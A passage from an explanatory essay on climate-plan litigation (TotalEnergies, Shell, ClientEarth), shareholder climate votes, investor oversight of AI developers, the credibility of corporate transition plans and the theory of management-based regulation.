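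The case returns to the pre-trial judge on 21 January 2027. According to Columbia Law School's *Recognizing Scope 3, Reserving the Remedy* (2026), that stage should show whether and how far the court will examine the new measures. A full answer may take longer, because a pre-trial judge mainly organises a case and the parties will need time to argue about the revised plan.

### How far adequacy review may go

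The June judgment was mainly a completeness review, and TotalEnergies argued that the court could do nothing more. But the Paris Court of Justice appears to have claimed at least some power to review adequacy, meaning whether the measures are good enough. It said that judges may check whether a plan contains "reasonable, concrete and consistent" measures suited to the risks, and whether the company effectively implements them.

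The two reviews are not always clearly distinct. The court made its finding of incompleteness only after deciding what the law meant by "environment" and "resulting from". A list of required contents helps a court, but the court still has to interpret it.

Columbia Law School sets out two readings of what the court may do next. On the narrower reading, the court will decide whether the new measures meet the law's requirements, but will not prescribe emission volumes, dates or investments. If the measures are inadequate, it will tell the company to try again. On the broader reading, the court cannot judge the measures without comparing them with recognised climate pathways. It would therefore have to comment on whether the company's path was compatible with 1.5°C, even if it never ordered a specific figure.

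Suppose TotalEnergies adds Scope 3 to its map and offers two measures, advice to customers on saving energy and more charging points for electric cars, while still expecting its Scope 3 emissions to rise from 342 million tonnes to about 400 million by 2030, as it forecast in its report for 2024. Under the narrower reading, a judge could ask whether the measures are specific, have a budget and bear some relation to the size of the risk. The charging points might pass this test, but the advice might fail.

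Under the broader reading, the judge would also ask how an increase of 17% fits with limiting warming to 1.5°C. In the Dutch case, the Court of Appeal could not choose a figure because the scenarios varied so widely. But a court can find that a plan falls outside a range without choosing a figure within it. In every scenario in the Dutch claimants' table, oil and gas fall by more than a quarter between 2019 and 2030, so none of them supports growth across the sector. TotalEnergies could reply that its gas replaces coal, or that other producers should shrink first. The judge would then have to assess that explanation and the evidence for it, which is easier than calculating the right percentage.

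The narrower reading fits better with the court's refusal to set a target. But a judge will find it hard to decide whether measures are "reasonable" without comparing them with something, and the court itself called 1.5°C an important benchmark. Perhaps the most likely outcome is that a court uses climate pathways as evidence of what a careful oil company would consider, but declines to include any of them in an order. A company with a stubborn board could then submit one weak plan after another, and the court might eventually have to impose a daily penalty or turn to Article 1252.

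### What a statutory plan duty gave the French court

Both courts accepted that an oil company has legal responsibilities for its effect on the climate, and that these include emissions from the fuel it sells. Both declined to set a percentage for emissions cuts. But the Dutch claimants obtained no order from the Court of Appeal, while the French claimants obtained one that TotalEnergies must obey during its appeal.

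The French law let the judges order the company to fill any gap they found in its plan, without setting a percentage for emissions cuts themselves. The Dutch claimants had asked for a percentage, and when the Court of Appeal could not determine one, it had no lesser remedy to grant. It might have been able to order Shell to produce a plan if the claimants had asked for that. But without a statute, the court would have had to invent the plan's contents, and Shell would have objected to each item.

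The law required TotalEnergies to publish a document and listed what it had to contain, so the judges could also check the document and see that Scope 3 was missing. The duty of care in the Dutch case came with no such list, and the court had to infer the duty's existence and extent from human rights, voluntary guidelines and scientific studies.

The plan duty also made it easier to answer the argument that other sellers would make up for any cut in production. The court could order a fuller risk map without the claimants proving that global emissions would fall. Milieudefensie says the French court rejected the argument that an obligation on one company would be ineffective. That is correct for the map, but the court did not decide whether a cut in TotalEnergies' production would reduce global emissions, because it did not order one. TotalEnergies can raise the point again when the court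 considers the company's measures.

Another advantage is that the French court can proceed in stages. It can require the company to explain how it intends to deal with its emissions, then judge the explanation. The Dutch courts had to decide in 2021 and 2024 what Shell should achieve by 2030, with no second hearing to review the company's proposals.

The French order is weaker in substance. TotalEnergies could comply with much of it by moving figures from its sustainability report into its vigilance plan. If the Dutch Supreme Court reinstates a percentage, Shell will have to meet a target that anyone can check, whereas the French claimants may still be arguing about what "reasonable" means. Having a statute did not make the French process quick either. According to the claimants, TotalEnergies published six vigilance plans during the proceedings, so the judges were always reviewing a plan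 that the company was about to replace.

A statute can also be repealed or amended. Lehmen argues that the Paris court has protected the French law from the retreat at EU level, because its ruling rests on a separate national act and on the OECD guidelines. Debevoise is more cautious, saying that French courts can apply stricter national rules only as far as the CSDDD allows. France must align its law with the directive by July 2028, and its parliament could narrow the duty when it does so. Legislators can also override judge-made duties. Columbia Law School reports that New Zealand's government has decided to use legislation to end a climate claim against companies before it reaches trial.

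Neither Dutch nor French law specifies how much a single company must do. The French law requires "appropriate" measures and leaves the company to propose them. That was enough for the court to deal with a plan that omitted about 90% of the company's emissions, but it is much less useful for judging a plan that covers all emissions and commits the company to little action. A legislature that wants courts to judge such a plan will have to state what they should compare it with.

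## Shareholder votes on climate plans and claims against directors

The groups that took Shell and TotalEnergies to court in The Hague and Paris acted as outsiders, but shareholders have rights within the company. If they think the directors are neglecting a climate plan, they can ask a court for permission to sue the directors, or vote against them or the plan at the annual meeting.

### Suing directors on the company's behalf

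Directors owe their duties to the company, so the company normally decides whether to sue them. But the directors usually make that decision on the company's behalf. A derivative claim lets a shareholder sue the directors in the company's name. Any compensation goes to the company, whereas an investor who sues over a misleading statement claims for their own loss.

In 2023 ClientEarth, which held 27 shares in Shell, asked the High Court in London for permission to bring a claim against Shell's eleven directors. Shell had set a target of net zero by 2050. It had also promised that by 2030 it would halve its Scope 1 and 2 emissions and cut the carbon intensity of its products by 20%. But it had no interim target for absolute Scope 3 emissions and was building 27 significant oil and gas projects. ClientEarth alleged that the directors had no reasonable route to their own target and were mismanaging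 a financial risk to the company.

ClientEarth's claim relied on two duties in the Companies Act 2006. Section 172 requires directors to act in the way they honestly consider most likely to promote the company's success for its members as a whole, and to have regard to matters including long-term consequences and the effect on the environment. Section 174 requires them to use reasonable care, skill and diligence. ClientEarth argued that, for a company like Shell, these general duties implied more specific ones, such as a duty to adopt strategies reasonably likely to meet its climate targets.

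Under the Act, the judge decides whether to give permission in two stages. The judge first asks whether the shareholder's evidence shows a prima facie case, meaning one that would succeed if the company gave no answer. If it does, the company joins the case for a full hearing. The judge must then refuse permission if a director trying to promote the company's success would not pursue the claim, or if the company has authorised or ratified the conduct. The judge must also consider whether the claimant is acting in good faith, and pay particular attention to the views of shareholders with no personal interest in the matter.

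Trower (2023) dismissed the application in *ClientEarth v Shell Plc* at the first stage. He also considered the later tests at that stage, because a claimant cannot show a prima facie case for permission without addressing the grounds on which a court would refuse it.

### Why the judge left the balance to the board

The section 172 claim was particularly hard to prove because the test is what the directors honestly believed. An unreasonable belief can be evidence of bad faith, but it is not itself a breach. The section 174 test is more objective, but ClientEarth still had to show that the board's approach fell outside the range of decisions reasonably open to it.

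Trower found the evidence too weak for that. It came mainly from a ClientEarth lawyer, who said he had no expertise in climate science or forecasting oil prices. Trower also noted that there was no universally accepted way for Shell to meet its targets, so it was hard to say that no reasonable board would have chosen Shell's approach.

The judge's main objection was that ClientEarth had considered climate risk in isolation. Directors have to weigh it against every other risk to the business, and he called that balancing "a classic management decision" which courts are ill-equipped to make. ClientEarth replied that it was not asking the court to choose a strategy, only to hold the directors to the one they had chosen. The judge thought courts should show the same restraint in either case. On this reasoning, adopting a plan does not give a company's directors a separate legal duty to carry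 it out.

Suppose the hypothetical steelmaker were English and its board shelved the direct reduction plant in 2027 because of low steel prices. A shareholder suing the directors would have to show that no reasonable board could have made that decision, or that the directors did not honestly think it was good for the company. Their earlier promise would be useful evidence, but it would not settle either point.

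A board that never considered the matter is in a weaker position. In the lecture *Directors’ duties and climate change*, the Supreme Court judge Sales (2025) describes the requirement to have regard to the environment as procedural, with no particular outcome required. If directors have not considered the company's interests at all, the court asks instead what an honest and intelligent director could reasonably have believed. This part of company law therefore puts more pressure on directors to discuss a plan than to carry it out.

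The judge also rejected the remedies ClientEarth sought. He considered an order that the directors adopt and implement a lawful climate strategy too imprecise to enforce. He saw no legitimate purpose in a declaration that they had breached their duties, and said that the right place to express a view on their conduct was a vote at the general meeting.

### What 27 shares were worth

The Act sets no minimum holding for a derivative claim, so ClientEarth could apply with 27 shares. But Trower treated the small holding as evidence against its good faith. He accepted that the charity sincerely believed the claim would benefit Shell, but asked whether it would have sued without its wider policy agenda. Because its stake was so small and the case so large and expensive, he inferred that its real interest was not in benefiting Shell.

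The judge also considered how other shareholders had voted. Shell's transition strategy won 88.4% of votes in 2021, and a progress report on it won 80% in 2022. The shareholders who backed ClientEarth's claim held about 0.17% of the shares, and others with a similar holding agreed with its arguments. A pension fund with 1% of Shell would have been harder to dismiss as a campaigner, but it would still have needed expert evidence and an answer to the judge's point about directors balancing competing considerations.

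The judge ordered ClientEarth to pay Shell's costs, although a company that chooses to take part at this stage does not normally recover them. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal on 14 November 2023 (ClientEarth, 2023).

In *ClientEarth v Shell*, Carnwath (2024) criticises the decision on almost every point. Lord Carnwath is a former Supreme Court judge who chaired the Law Commission, the body behind the reforms to directors' duties and derivative claims. He observes that in challenges to public authorities' decisions, a lawyer's statement routinely sets out the facts and nobody demands an expert. He says the lack of a universally accepted method does not answer an allegation that the directors had no credible method. He also thinks a declaration would have had a powerful effect, because the board would have felt bound to act on it.

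Carnwath's criticism of the evidence ruling is persuasive, since the court had only to decide whether the case deserved a full hearing. His answer on balancing is less convincing. He says the directors had already struck the balance when they adopted the strategy, so the only remaining issue was whether they had credible policies to achieve it. But directors have to keep an open mind as circumstances change, and a balance struck in 2021 may look wrong by 2023. His argument also depends on the company having a target. A board worried about this argument could withdraw its target, which is the opposite of what ClientEarth wanted. ClientEarth says that after the claim began, Shell weakened its strategy by dropping its targets for reducing oil production.

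### Claims by people who are not shareholders

Three days before the Shell judgment, the Court of Appeal rejected a claim against the directors of the company that runs the Universities Superannuation Scheme (USS), Britain's largest private pension fund. Two academics, Ewan McGaughey and Neil Davies, had challenged cuts to pensions and the fund's failure to sell its fossil fuel investments. They argued that the directors had used their powers improperly by holding investments likely to lose money.

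The claimants belonged to the pension scheme but were not members of the company, as only the directors were. They therefore could not use the procedure in the Companies Act and had to rely on older case law, which required them to show that the company had suffered a loss, that this loss was reflected in their own, and that the directors had benefited from the breach. The court found no prima facie case of loss to the company, because the investments belonged to the pension fund and the company was only its trustee. It also gave little weight to a survey in which most respondents wanted the fund to divest, because few scheme members had answered it.

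McGaughey (2025), in *Fossil fuel divestment, directors' duties, and derivative claims*, argues that this distinction ignores economic reality, since members' contributions pay for the company as well as the fund. He also complains that the court did not mention evidence that renewable energy had outperformed fossil fuels over ten years, or the fund's losses on Russian investments. He is the losing claimant, but his complaint about standing has some merit, because if only the directors are members of a company, nobody else can use the statutory procedure against them.

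The court suggested that the academics could have sued as beneficiaries of the trust instead. Lady Justice Asplin, quoted by USS (2023), said she was surprised by the form of their claim. McGaughey replies that earlier cases had appeared to rule out a claim as beneficiaries, and that the judges first raised the option on the afternoon before the hearing. The ruling therefore leaves pension savers a possible but narrow and untested way to sue.

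### Votes on climate plans

A "say on climate" is a shareholder vote on a company's climate plan or its progress. The hedge fund TCI started the campaign for these votes, and in 2020 the Spanish airport operator Aena became the first company whose shareholders agreed to hold one every year. In most countries the board decides whether to call a vote, how often, and on what text. The vote is normally advisory, so a board that loses can still keep its plan.

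Shareholders can also propose their own resolutions. In Britain, a company's articles usually let shareholders give the board binding instructions if 75% of votes are in favour. Resolutions from the campaign group Follow This won 30.47% of votes at Shell in 2021 and 20.29% in 2022, which is enough to embarrass a board but far below the threshold for directing it.

Boards usually win votes on their own climate plans with around 90% support. Woodside, an Australian oil and gas producer, is the main exception. In 2022 about 49% of votes went against its climate report, and in April 2024 about 58% went against its revised plan, the first time a majority had rejected a company's climate plan anywhere. At the same meeting, shareholders re-elected the chair, who was responsible for the plan, with more than 80% support. A year later Woodside approved a large gas export project in Louisiana.

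BP's chair faced a shareholder protest in 2025 after the board declined to hold a vote on a new strategy. Shareholders had approved the company's climate plan in 2022 with about 88% support. In February 2025, BP raised planned spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion a year and cut its low-carbon investment by more than $5 billion a year. Some investors asked for a vote on the change, but the board refused. At the annual meeting that April, about 24% of votes went against the chair, Helge Lund, a very large share for such an election.

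Investors' reasons for the protest vote are unclear. Some fund managers announced that they were voting against Lund because of the climate reversal, but BP's shares had also performed poorly, and Elliott, an activist hedge fund with a stake of about 5%, was pressing the company to cut costs and spend less on renewable energy. Lund had already said he would leave. A vote against a director does not record the voter's reason, so investors who wanted a stronger climate plan and investors who wanted none could both have voted against him.

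Support for climate resolutions has weakened since the early 2020s. BlackRock, the world's largest investment firm, backed 47% of shareholder proposals on environmental, social and governance issues in 2021 but had significantly reduced its support by 2024, according to Sales. In May 2025 about a fifth of votes at Shell supported a resolution asking how its plans to sell more gas fitted its climate commitments. In February 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission made it easier for companies to leave such resolutions off the ballot. For the 2026 season its staff stopped giving a view on most disputes about exclusion, so companies could omit more resolutions at their own legal risk. A fall in the number of votes may therefore reflect the rules as well as investors' opinions.

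Advisory votes on climate plans can protect directors. Shell's advisory vote counted against ClientEarth in its claim against the company's directors, though many shareholders may have voted for the strategy because it was better than nothing. Investors who sell their shares in protest can add to this protection, because fewer critics remain to vote at the next meeting. ClientEarth reports that the Church of England Pensions Board sold its Shell shares.

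### Whether investors can police a plan

Shareholders can hold a company to its plan only if they have a reason to care about the harm, enough information to judge the plan, and the power to change the board.

Oil company shareholders meet these conditions only partly. They bear some of the cost of climate change, especially pension funds that invest across the whole economy and lose money if floods and heatwaves reduce growth. But a fund may gain more from one company's extra oil profits than it loses from that company's share of the damage. Investors can compare Shell's reported emissions with its targets, though ClientEarth needed a very long witness statement to argue that the two did not match, and the judge still wanted expert evidence.

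Shareholders have real power over the board but seldom use it. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small hedge fund, persuaded ExxonMobil's shareholders to replace a quarter of the board. It won by arguing that the company's failure to diversify had contributed to poor financial returns. It later gave up activism and voted against a resolution asking ExxonMobil to cut its emissions. The campaign is good evidence that shareholders will replace directors when they think it will make them money, but weaker evidence that they will do so to protect other people.

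### Investors in AI developers

Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that investors, insurers, auditors and large customers can encourage AI companies to manage risk. They want companies to make standardised disclosures so that markets can price the danger, but they do not claim that markets alone can protect society. They express the value of an AI investment as

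RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

where RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the investor's expected return, σ(X) is how much the return varies, and λ is how strongly the investor dislikes that variation.

Suppose a developer has a 99% chance of earning $10 billion from a model and a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $2 trillion of damage. If the company fails, its shareholders can lose only what they have invested, say $50 billion. Their expected return is $9.4 billion, with a standard deviation of about $6 billion. Even if they subtract half the standard deviation to account for risk (a λ of 0.5), the investment is worth about $6.4 billion to them. If the full $2 trillion of damage is counted, the expected result is a loss of about $10 billion.

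Better disclosure would not close that gap, because investors who knew all these figures would still want the company to go ahead. Moreira Tomei and colleagues note that E(X) leaves out harm to others unless someone includes it. Insurance or liability rules could make the company pay for more of the damage, but not for damage that far exceeds what it and its insurers own. A pension fund with shares in every industry would lose much more than $50 billion in such an accident, so it has more reason to object, but it may own very little of the developer.

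Investors would also struggle to assess an AI developer's plan. A shareholder in the steelmaker can check each year whether a furnace is under construction, but a safety framework may depend on confidential tests of whether a model can help someone make a weapon, and publishing the details could be dangerous. A large private investor may be able to negotiate access to more information than the public gets, but it usually has to keep that information confidential and has a financial interest in a successful launch.

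Control of the board varies between companies:

- **Microsoft** has widely spread shares, so its investors could in principle replace the directors.
- **Meta and Alphabet** have special shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta, and Alphabet's two founders have just over half of theirs.
- **OpenAI**'s business has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. A non-profit foundation appoints its directors and can remove them.
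- **Anthropic** is also a public benefit corporation. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of its board, although a large enough majority of shareholders can change that arrangement.

At Meta, a resolution that won three-quarters of the votes outside Zuckerberg's control would receive only about 29% of the total vote. Investors at OpenAI and Anthropic have less formal power than those at Microsoft, partly because the founders of both companies wanted somebody other than profit-seeking investors to have the final say on safety.

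In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board, which formally controlled the company, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Microsoft helped to reverse the decision even though it had no vote on the board. Investors without voting rights can evidently put strong pressure on an AI developer, but on that occasion they used it against the board that was supposed to supervise management.

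Shareholders have so far used resolutions on AI mostly to ask for reports. At Microsoft in December 2023, about 21% of votes supported a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. Similar proposals at Meta and Alphabet in 2024 each won less than a fifth of the vote, partly because of the voting power of the founders' shares. The same year, proposals for reports on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines won about 37% at Apple and 43% at Netflix, which is high for a first attempt. But Netflix does not develop frontier models, and the shareholders behind these five proposals did not ask any company to state what it would do if a model became dangerous.

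A shareholder who wanted to sue an AI developer's directors would usually do so in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Directors there can be liable for failing in bad faith to monitor a central risk. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court allowed such a claim against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for overseeing food safety. Directors of a frontier AI developer might face a similar claim if they never discussed dangerous capabilities, but they would be much safer from liability if they discussed those capabilities and then approved a weak safety framework, as Shell's directors were in England.

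The directors of a public benefit corporation must also balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Only shareholders can sue over that balance, so someone harmed by a developer's model who owned no shares could not bring such a claim. Those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At a private developer worth $500 billion, they would need shares worth $10 billion.

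OpenAI's arrangement with Delaware's attorney general relies on a public official instead. When the company restructured in October 2025, it agreed that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security matters.

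## Whether climate plans are credible and whether mandates change conduct

Courts and shareholders judge one company's plan at a time, while researchers have assessed the plans and targets of many companies at once. They have studied whether the plans are good, whether companies keep the targets in them, and whether a legal duty changes what companies do. They know much more about the quality of plans than about the effect of legal duties, which is what a legislator would most want to know.

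### The quality of published plans

In 2025, 84% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 disclosed a climate target, compared with 34% of companies in the much broader Russell 3000, according to Tonello's *Emission Impossible* (2026). Far fewer companies explain how they will meet their targets.

*Publicly-listed companies lack credible climate transition plans*, from the investor-led Transition Pathway Initiative, summarises a September 2025 assessment by researchers at the London School of Economics. The researchers used the disclosures of more than 2,000 listed companies to score how well each one managed climate change. The average score was level 3, and the highest possible was level 5. Down To Earth's *Publicly listed companies falling short on climate plans* explains that a company at level 3 considers climate change in its day-to-day decisions but not in its strategy or major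 investments. Fewer than 1% of companies disclosed plans to phase out spending on carbon-intensive assets, and 2% had aligned their capital spending with their long-term targets.

No company assessed by the Transition Pathway Initiative (TPI) met every requirement for a level 5 transition plan (Russell, 2025, *TPI Ltd. Chair’s reflection on the State of the Corporate Transition 2025*). Many also failed easier tests. *Most Corporate Climate Transition Plans Aren’t Credible, Study Finds* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports that 22% lacked a climate policy, an emissions target or figures for their operational emissions, and about a third did not disclose material Scope 3 emissions.

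The hypothetical steelmaker would be a rare exception on investment, because it plans to replace three-quarters of its blast furnaces and states the cost. But the researchers worked from disclosures, so they could not tell whether a company had no investment plan or had kept it confidential. They also could not tell whether a board intended to do what it had published.

NewClimate Institute, a German research organisation, and the campaign group Carbon Market Watch study fewer companies in more depth. Their 2025 review covered 20 of the world's largest companies in technology, fast fashion, food and agriculture, and car making. Carbon Market Watch's *No corporation gets top marks for its climate strategy report* (2025) says that none received even the middle grade for its climate strategy. The previous year's review covered 51 companies, which reported emissions equal to about 16% of the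 world's total. Their median planned cut by 2030, including supply chains, was about 30%, but the reviewers thought at least 43% was necessary (Trellis, *Steeper corporate emissions cuts needed*). The reviewers choose very large companies with prominent pledges, so their results are weak evidence about ordinary listed companies.

CDP, a non-profit organisation that collects environmental data from companies, looks for 23 indicators of a credible climate transition plan. In 2025, 47% of the companies that gave it climate data disclosed information on at least eight of them, and 15% on at least 16, according to CDP's *Climate transition plans*. Both shares were records, and CDP concludes that ambition and action are getting stronger.

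The numbers alone do not support that conclusion, because CDP counts what companies disclose, and a weak target counts as a disclosed target. The headline figure also depends heavily on how many indicators CDP requires. Reuters' *Fewer than one in 200 companies have credible climate plans, says CDP* reported that in an earlier round, only 81 of 18,600 companies, or 0.4%, disclosed information on all 21 indicators CDP then used. Much of the difference between 0.4% and 47% comes from requiring eight indicators instead of all of them.

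Reports under the CSRD are consistent with CDP's data. EFRAG found that 69% of companies reporting under the European standards disclosed a transition plan for the 2025 financial year, up from 55% for 2024 (Carrilho, 2026, *Climate Transition Plan Disclosure Rises to 69% Among EU Companies*). The share also rose among companies that reported in both years, so a change in the sample does not explain the whole increase.

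The increase came while the EU was dismantling Article 22. Companies may have written plans because they did not want to tell investors they had none. They may equally have started work on the plans in 2024, when they still expected Article 22 to apply, and published them later. EFRAG's figures cannot separate these explanations because it had no comparable group of companies outside the CSRD, and the figures also include bad plans.

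### Why assessors disagree about the same company

In *To make progress on climate we need to hold companies to account*, NewClimate Institute complains that many of the companies it criticises have targets validated by the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks them against climate pathways. The two assessors can reach opposite verdicts from the same documents without either making a factual mistake, because they ask different questions, as the steelmaker's plan illustrates.

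- **Disclosure or substance.** CDP would credit the steelmaker for reporting a 35% target. NewClimate Institute would ask whether 35% was enough.
- **Which emissions count.** An assessor who looks only at Scopes 1 and 2 sees a plan with money behind it, while one who includes Scope 3 sees no target for the mines or for customers.
- **Total emissions or emissions per tonne.** Under the plan, emissions per tonne of steel fall from 2.34 to 1.49 tonnes of CO2. A recession could cut total emissions about as far, but each tonne of steel would be as dirty as before.
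- **The benchmark.** The plan might fit a pathway that gives heavy industry more time, yet it falls short of the 45% cut needed worldwide.
- **Promises or results.** One assessor grades the plan for 2030, while another looks at what has happened to emissions so far.

The same assessor can rate companies poorly on transition planning but better on actual progress. Simon Dietz, who works on the Transition Pathway Initiative's research, called the results on planning "dismal" but said that a measure of actual progress against predictions could be read as "reasonably encouraging", according to Sustainable Investor. In most of the eight high-emitting sectors his team studied, companies were on average cutting emissions fast enough to keep warming below 2°C, but not to 1.5°C.

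A plan's grade doesn't measure a company's effect on the climate. A power company without a good plan may still cut its emissions by closing a coal plant, because gas and wind have become cheaper or because it has to pay for its carbon. A company with an excellent plan may have rising emissions while it waits for new plants to open.

NewClimate Institute points out in *Transition-specific alignment targets* that a company's Scope 3 figures may not be comparable from one year to the next, because its business model and market share change. A young company that makes electric cars will report higher emissions as it grows, even if each car it sells replaces a petrol car. The institute suggests adding targets for the specific changes each industry must make. A steelmaker's target might be the share of its steel made without coal, which an assessor could check without deciding how much of the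 world's carbon budget the company deserves.

### Whether companies keep their targets

Grades for climate plans are in effect predictions of whether companies will do what they plan, and for older targets researchers can check what happened. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had reported to CDP an emissions target ending in 2020. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of the company's Scope 1 or Scope 2 emissions. The average target was a cut of about 24%. Together the companies emitted 2.5 billion tonnes of Scope 1 greenhouse gases in 2020, around 5% of the world's total.

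| Outcome by 2021 | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Reported missing it | 88 | 8.5% |
| Stopped reporting on it before the deadline | 320 | 30.7% |

The researchers classed a target as "disappeared" if the company had not reported meeting it and no longer mentioned it to CDP in 2021. In 2020, for example, Finnair did not mention its target for that year in its financial statements, and it had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045 (Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability*, 2025).

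The companies that dropped their targets cut emissions about as much as those that met theirs, and some had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one. But they were more likely to have been behind schedule in earlier years. The researchers could calculate the outcome for targets that covered total emissions, and 63% of the companies with such targets would have missed them. The pandemic explains few of the dropped targets, because only 15% of the companies dropped theirs in 2020.

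The failures drew little attention. Twelve companies issued press releases about the outcome of their targets, and all twelve announced success. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of those companies acknowledged the failure in their reports. News media covered three of the failures and none of the targets that disappeared. Share prices and trading volumes did not react significantly when the results came out. Companies that missed their targets did not suffer a significant fall in their environmental ratings or face more shareholder proposals on the environment, though one rating agency marked down those that had missed an unambitious target.

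Announcing a target, by contrast, brought a company better environmental ratings and more favourable media coverage. A board could therefore benefit from announcing a target and face almost no consequences for missing it, particularly if it kept quiet about the failure.

The three failures that reached the news were at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan, a clothing maker, and all three companies had disclosed them in their own reports. Over about two weeks around the coverage, FedEx shares did 4.2% worse than expected and Kraft Heinz shares 5.8% worse. This is weak evidence, since there are only two share prices and other news may have moved them. But if the press learns of failures only when companies disclose them, it will punish companies for being honest.

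Companies in general probably perform worse than the study's figures suggest. The sample consisted of companies that chose to set a target and report to CDP, and they were larger and had better environmental records than other companies reporting to CDP. It excluded any company that had stopped reporting. Companies themselves judged whether they had met their targets, though the researchers confirmed that those claiming success had cut emissions more than those admitting failure. The study covers targets ending in 2020, most of them modest, and companies may find it harder to cut emissions by half than by a quarter.

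A legislator could more easily address the 31% of targets that companies silently dropped than the 9% they admitted missing. A law could require every company to state, on the date a target expires, whether it met the target. An official could check this without taking a view on climate science. Article 22 would probably have made it a breach to drop a target silently, because it required companies to describe their progress every year.

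### When the law should require a plan

Climate policy was not the first field in which governments made companies write plans. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, set out a theory of when such laws make sense. They divide a company's work into planning, acting and producing results, and distinguish three kinds of rule according to the stage at which the government intervenes:

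- **Technology-based regulation** tells companies which equipment or methods to use. A law might require every steelworks to install a certain filter.
- **Performance-based regulation** sets a result, such as a limit on emissions, and lets companies decide how to reach it. Carbon markets and pollution taxes also belong here, because the regulator still has to measure results.
- **Management-based regulation** requires companies to study the risks they create and plan how to reduce them. The law may or may not also require them to carry out the plan.

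Rules that prescribe a technology work best when companies are alike and their methods change slowly, because one instruction then suits them all. Rules that limit the harm itself work best when the government can measure that harm cheaply. Requiring plans makes most sense when neither condition holds, because companies know their own operations far better than an inspector does and can use that knowledge to work out how to reduce the harm.

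Since 1996, for example, the US Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry plants to identify the points where contamination could occur, set a limit for each, monitor it and correct any failure. Inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them, which does not reveal bacteria. The department could not rely on laboratory tests instead, because some meat has to leave the plant before the results arrive. Plants also differ too much for one set of instructions.

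Carbon dioxide does not fit this description well. Coglianese and Lazer cite it as a pollutant that governments can measure easily, by calculating emissions from the fuel a company burns. Their theory suggests regulating a steelworks by limiting its emissions or charging for them, as the EU's carbon market does. Supporters of Article 22 could reasonably answer that this year's emissions do not show whether a company will be ready for 2050, and that Scope 3 emissions are much harder to measure. But these points support planning as an addition to a carbon price rather than a substitute for it. The theory gives stronger support to planning duties for risks that nobody can yet measure well, which may include those from AI.

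The theory also predicts when a duty to adopt a plan will be enough. Planning costs a company *C*, and carrying out the plan brings it a gain or loss *M*. The company learns *M* only by planning, so beforehand it can only estimate the expected value, E(*M*). Without a law, the company will plan if E(*M*) is greater than *C*, and carry out the plan if *M* turns out to be positive.

| Planning looks worthwhile to the company | Carrying out the plan pays | What the law has to require |
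|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | A plan |
| Yes | No | Implementation |
| No | No | A plan and its implementation |

If the steelmaker has never studied making steel from scrap, a law that requires it to do so may lead it to discover that an electric arc furnace would save money, and to build one without further pressure. But if the direct reduction plant loses money even after the company has paid for its carbon emissions, the company will describe the plant in its plan and not build it. The Commission's proposal to drop the words "put into effect" would therefore have had almost no effect on the arc furnace, but the direct reduction plant would not have been built. Coglianese and Lazer think the case in the bottom row of the table is probably the most common.

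A law that requires companies to carry out whatever plans they have can discourage them from planning. In one of their examples, a company sees a 10% chance that planning will save it $1 million, so E(*M*) is $100,000, and it will plan if that costs less. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that helps only the public, and that the regulator will make the company spend $2 million on it. E(*M*) falls to minus $100,000, and the company decides not to plan. This supports the worry that legal claims based on voluntary climate plans will discourage companies from having any. A duty to implement plans therefore needs to be combined with a duty to adopt them, so that a company cannot avoid the first duty by not planning.

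### What planning laws have achieved

The best evidence on planning duties comes from American factories that use toxic chemicals. Massachusetts, for example, requires large users to trace how chemicals move through a plant and write a plan for using less of them. A state-authorised planner must certify the plan, but the company does not have to carry it out or show it to the public. In an early survey cited by Coglianese and Lazer, about 80% of plants said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. That is encouraging, but the figure could include plants that carried out only a few of their projects, and the plants might have done the same without the law.

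Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used a better method. Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, so she could compare how releases changed in those states and in the others. Her data covered just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Stavins and Miller write in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on the research project, that plants subject to a planning law reduced their releases more than other plants did and were more likely to take steps to use fewer toxic chemicals. The estimated effect was nearly 30%, but it lasted only about six years after a law took effect.

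One plausible reason the effect faded is that companies found the cheap improvements, such as fixing leaks or switching solvents, while preparing their first plans and had fewer left to find later. If so, the laws worked as the theory predicts for a duty to plan without a duty to implement, by getting companies to do things that were worth doing anyway.

The comparison also has weaknesses. States that passed planning laws may have differed from the others in ways that affected pollution, such as having stronger environmental groups. The figures came from the plants' own reports to a federal register. Plants have to report a chemical only if they handle more than a certain amount of it, so a plant that drops just below the threshold disappears from the data while still polluting. A companion paper from the same project estimated that this could account for up to 40% of the apparent decline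 in Massachusetts (Stavins and Miller). The other states with planning laws may have had a similar problem, but plants in states without such laws also reported under federal thresholds, so Bennear's result can't simply be reduced by 40%.

*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a separate study of state programmes and a 1990 federal law, also found strong evidence that such measures can affect pollution, with effects that varied by type of programme. It adds some support to Bennear's result but does not confirm it independently, because both studies measured toxic releases from American plants and could be affected by the same errors in how plants report them.

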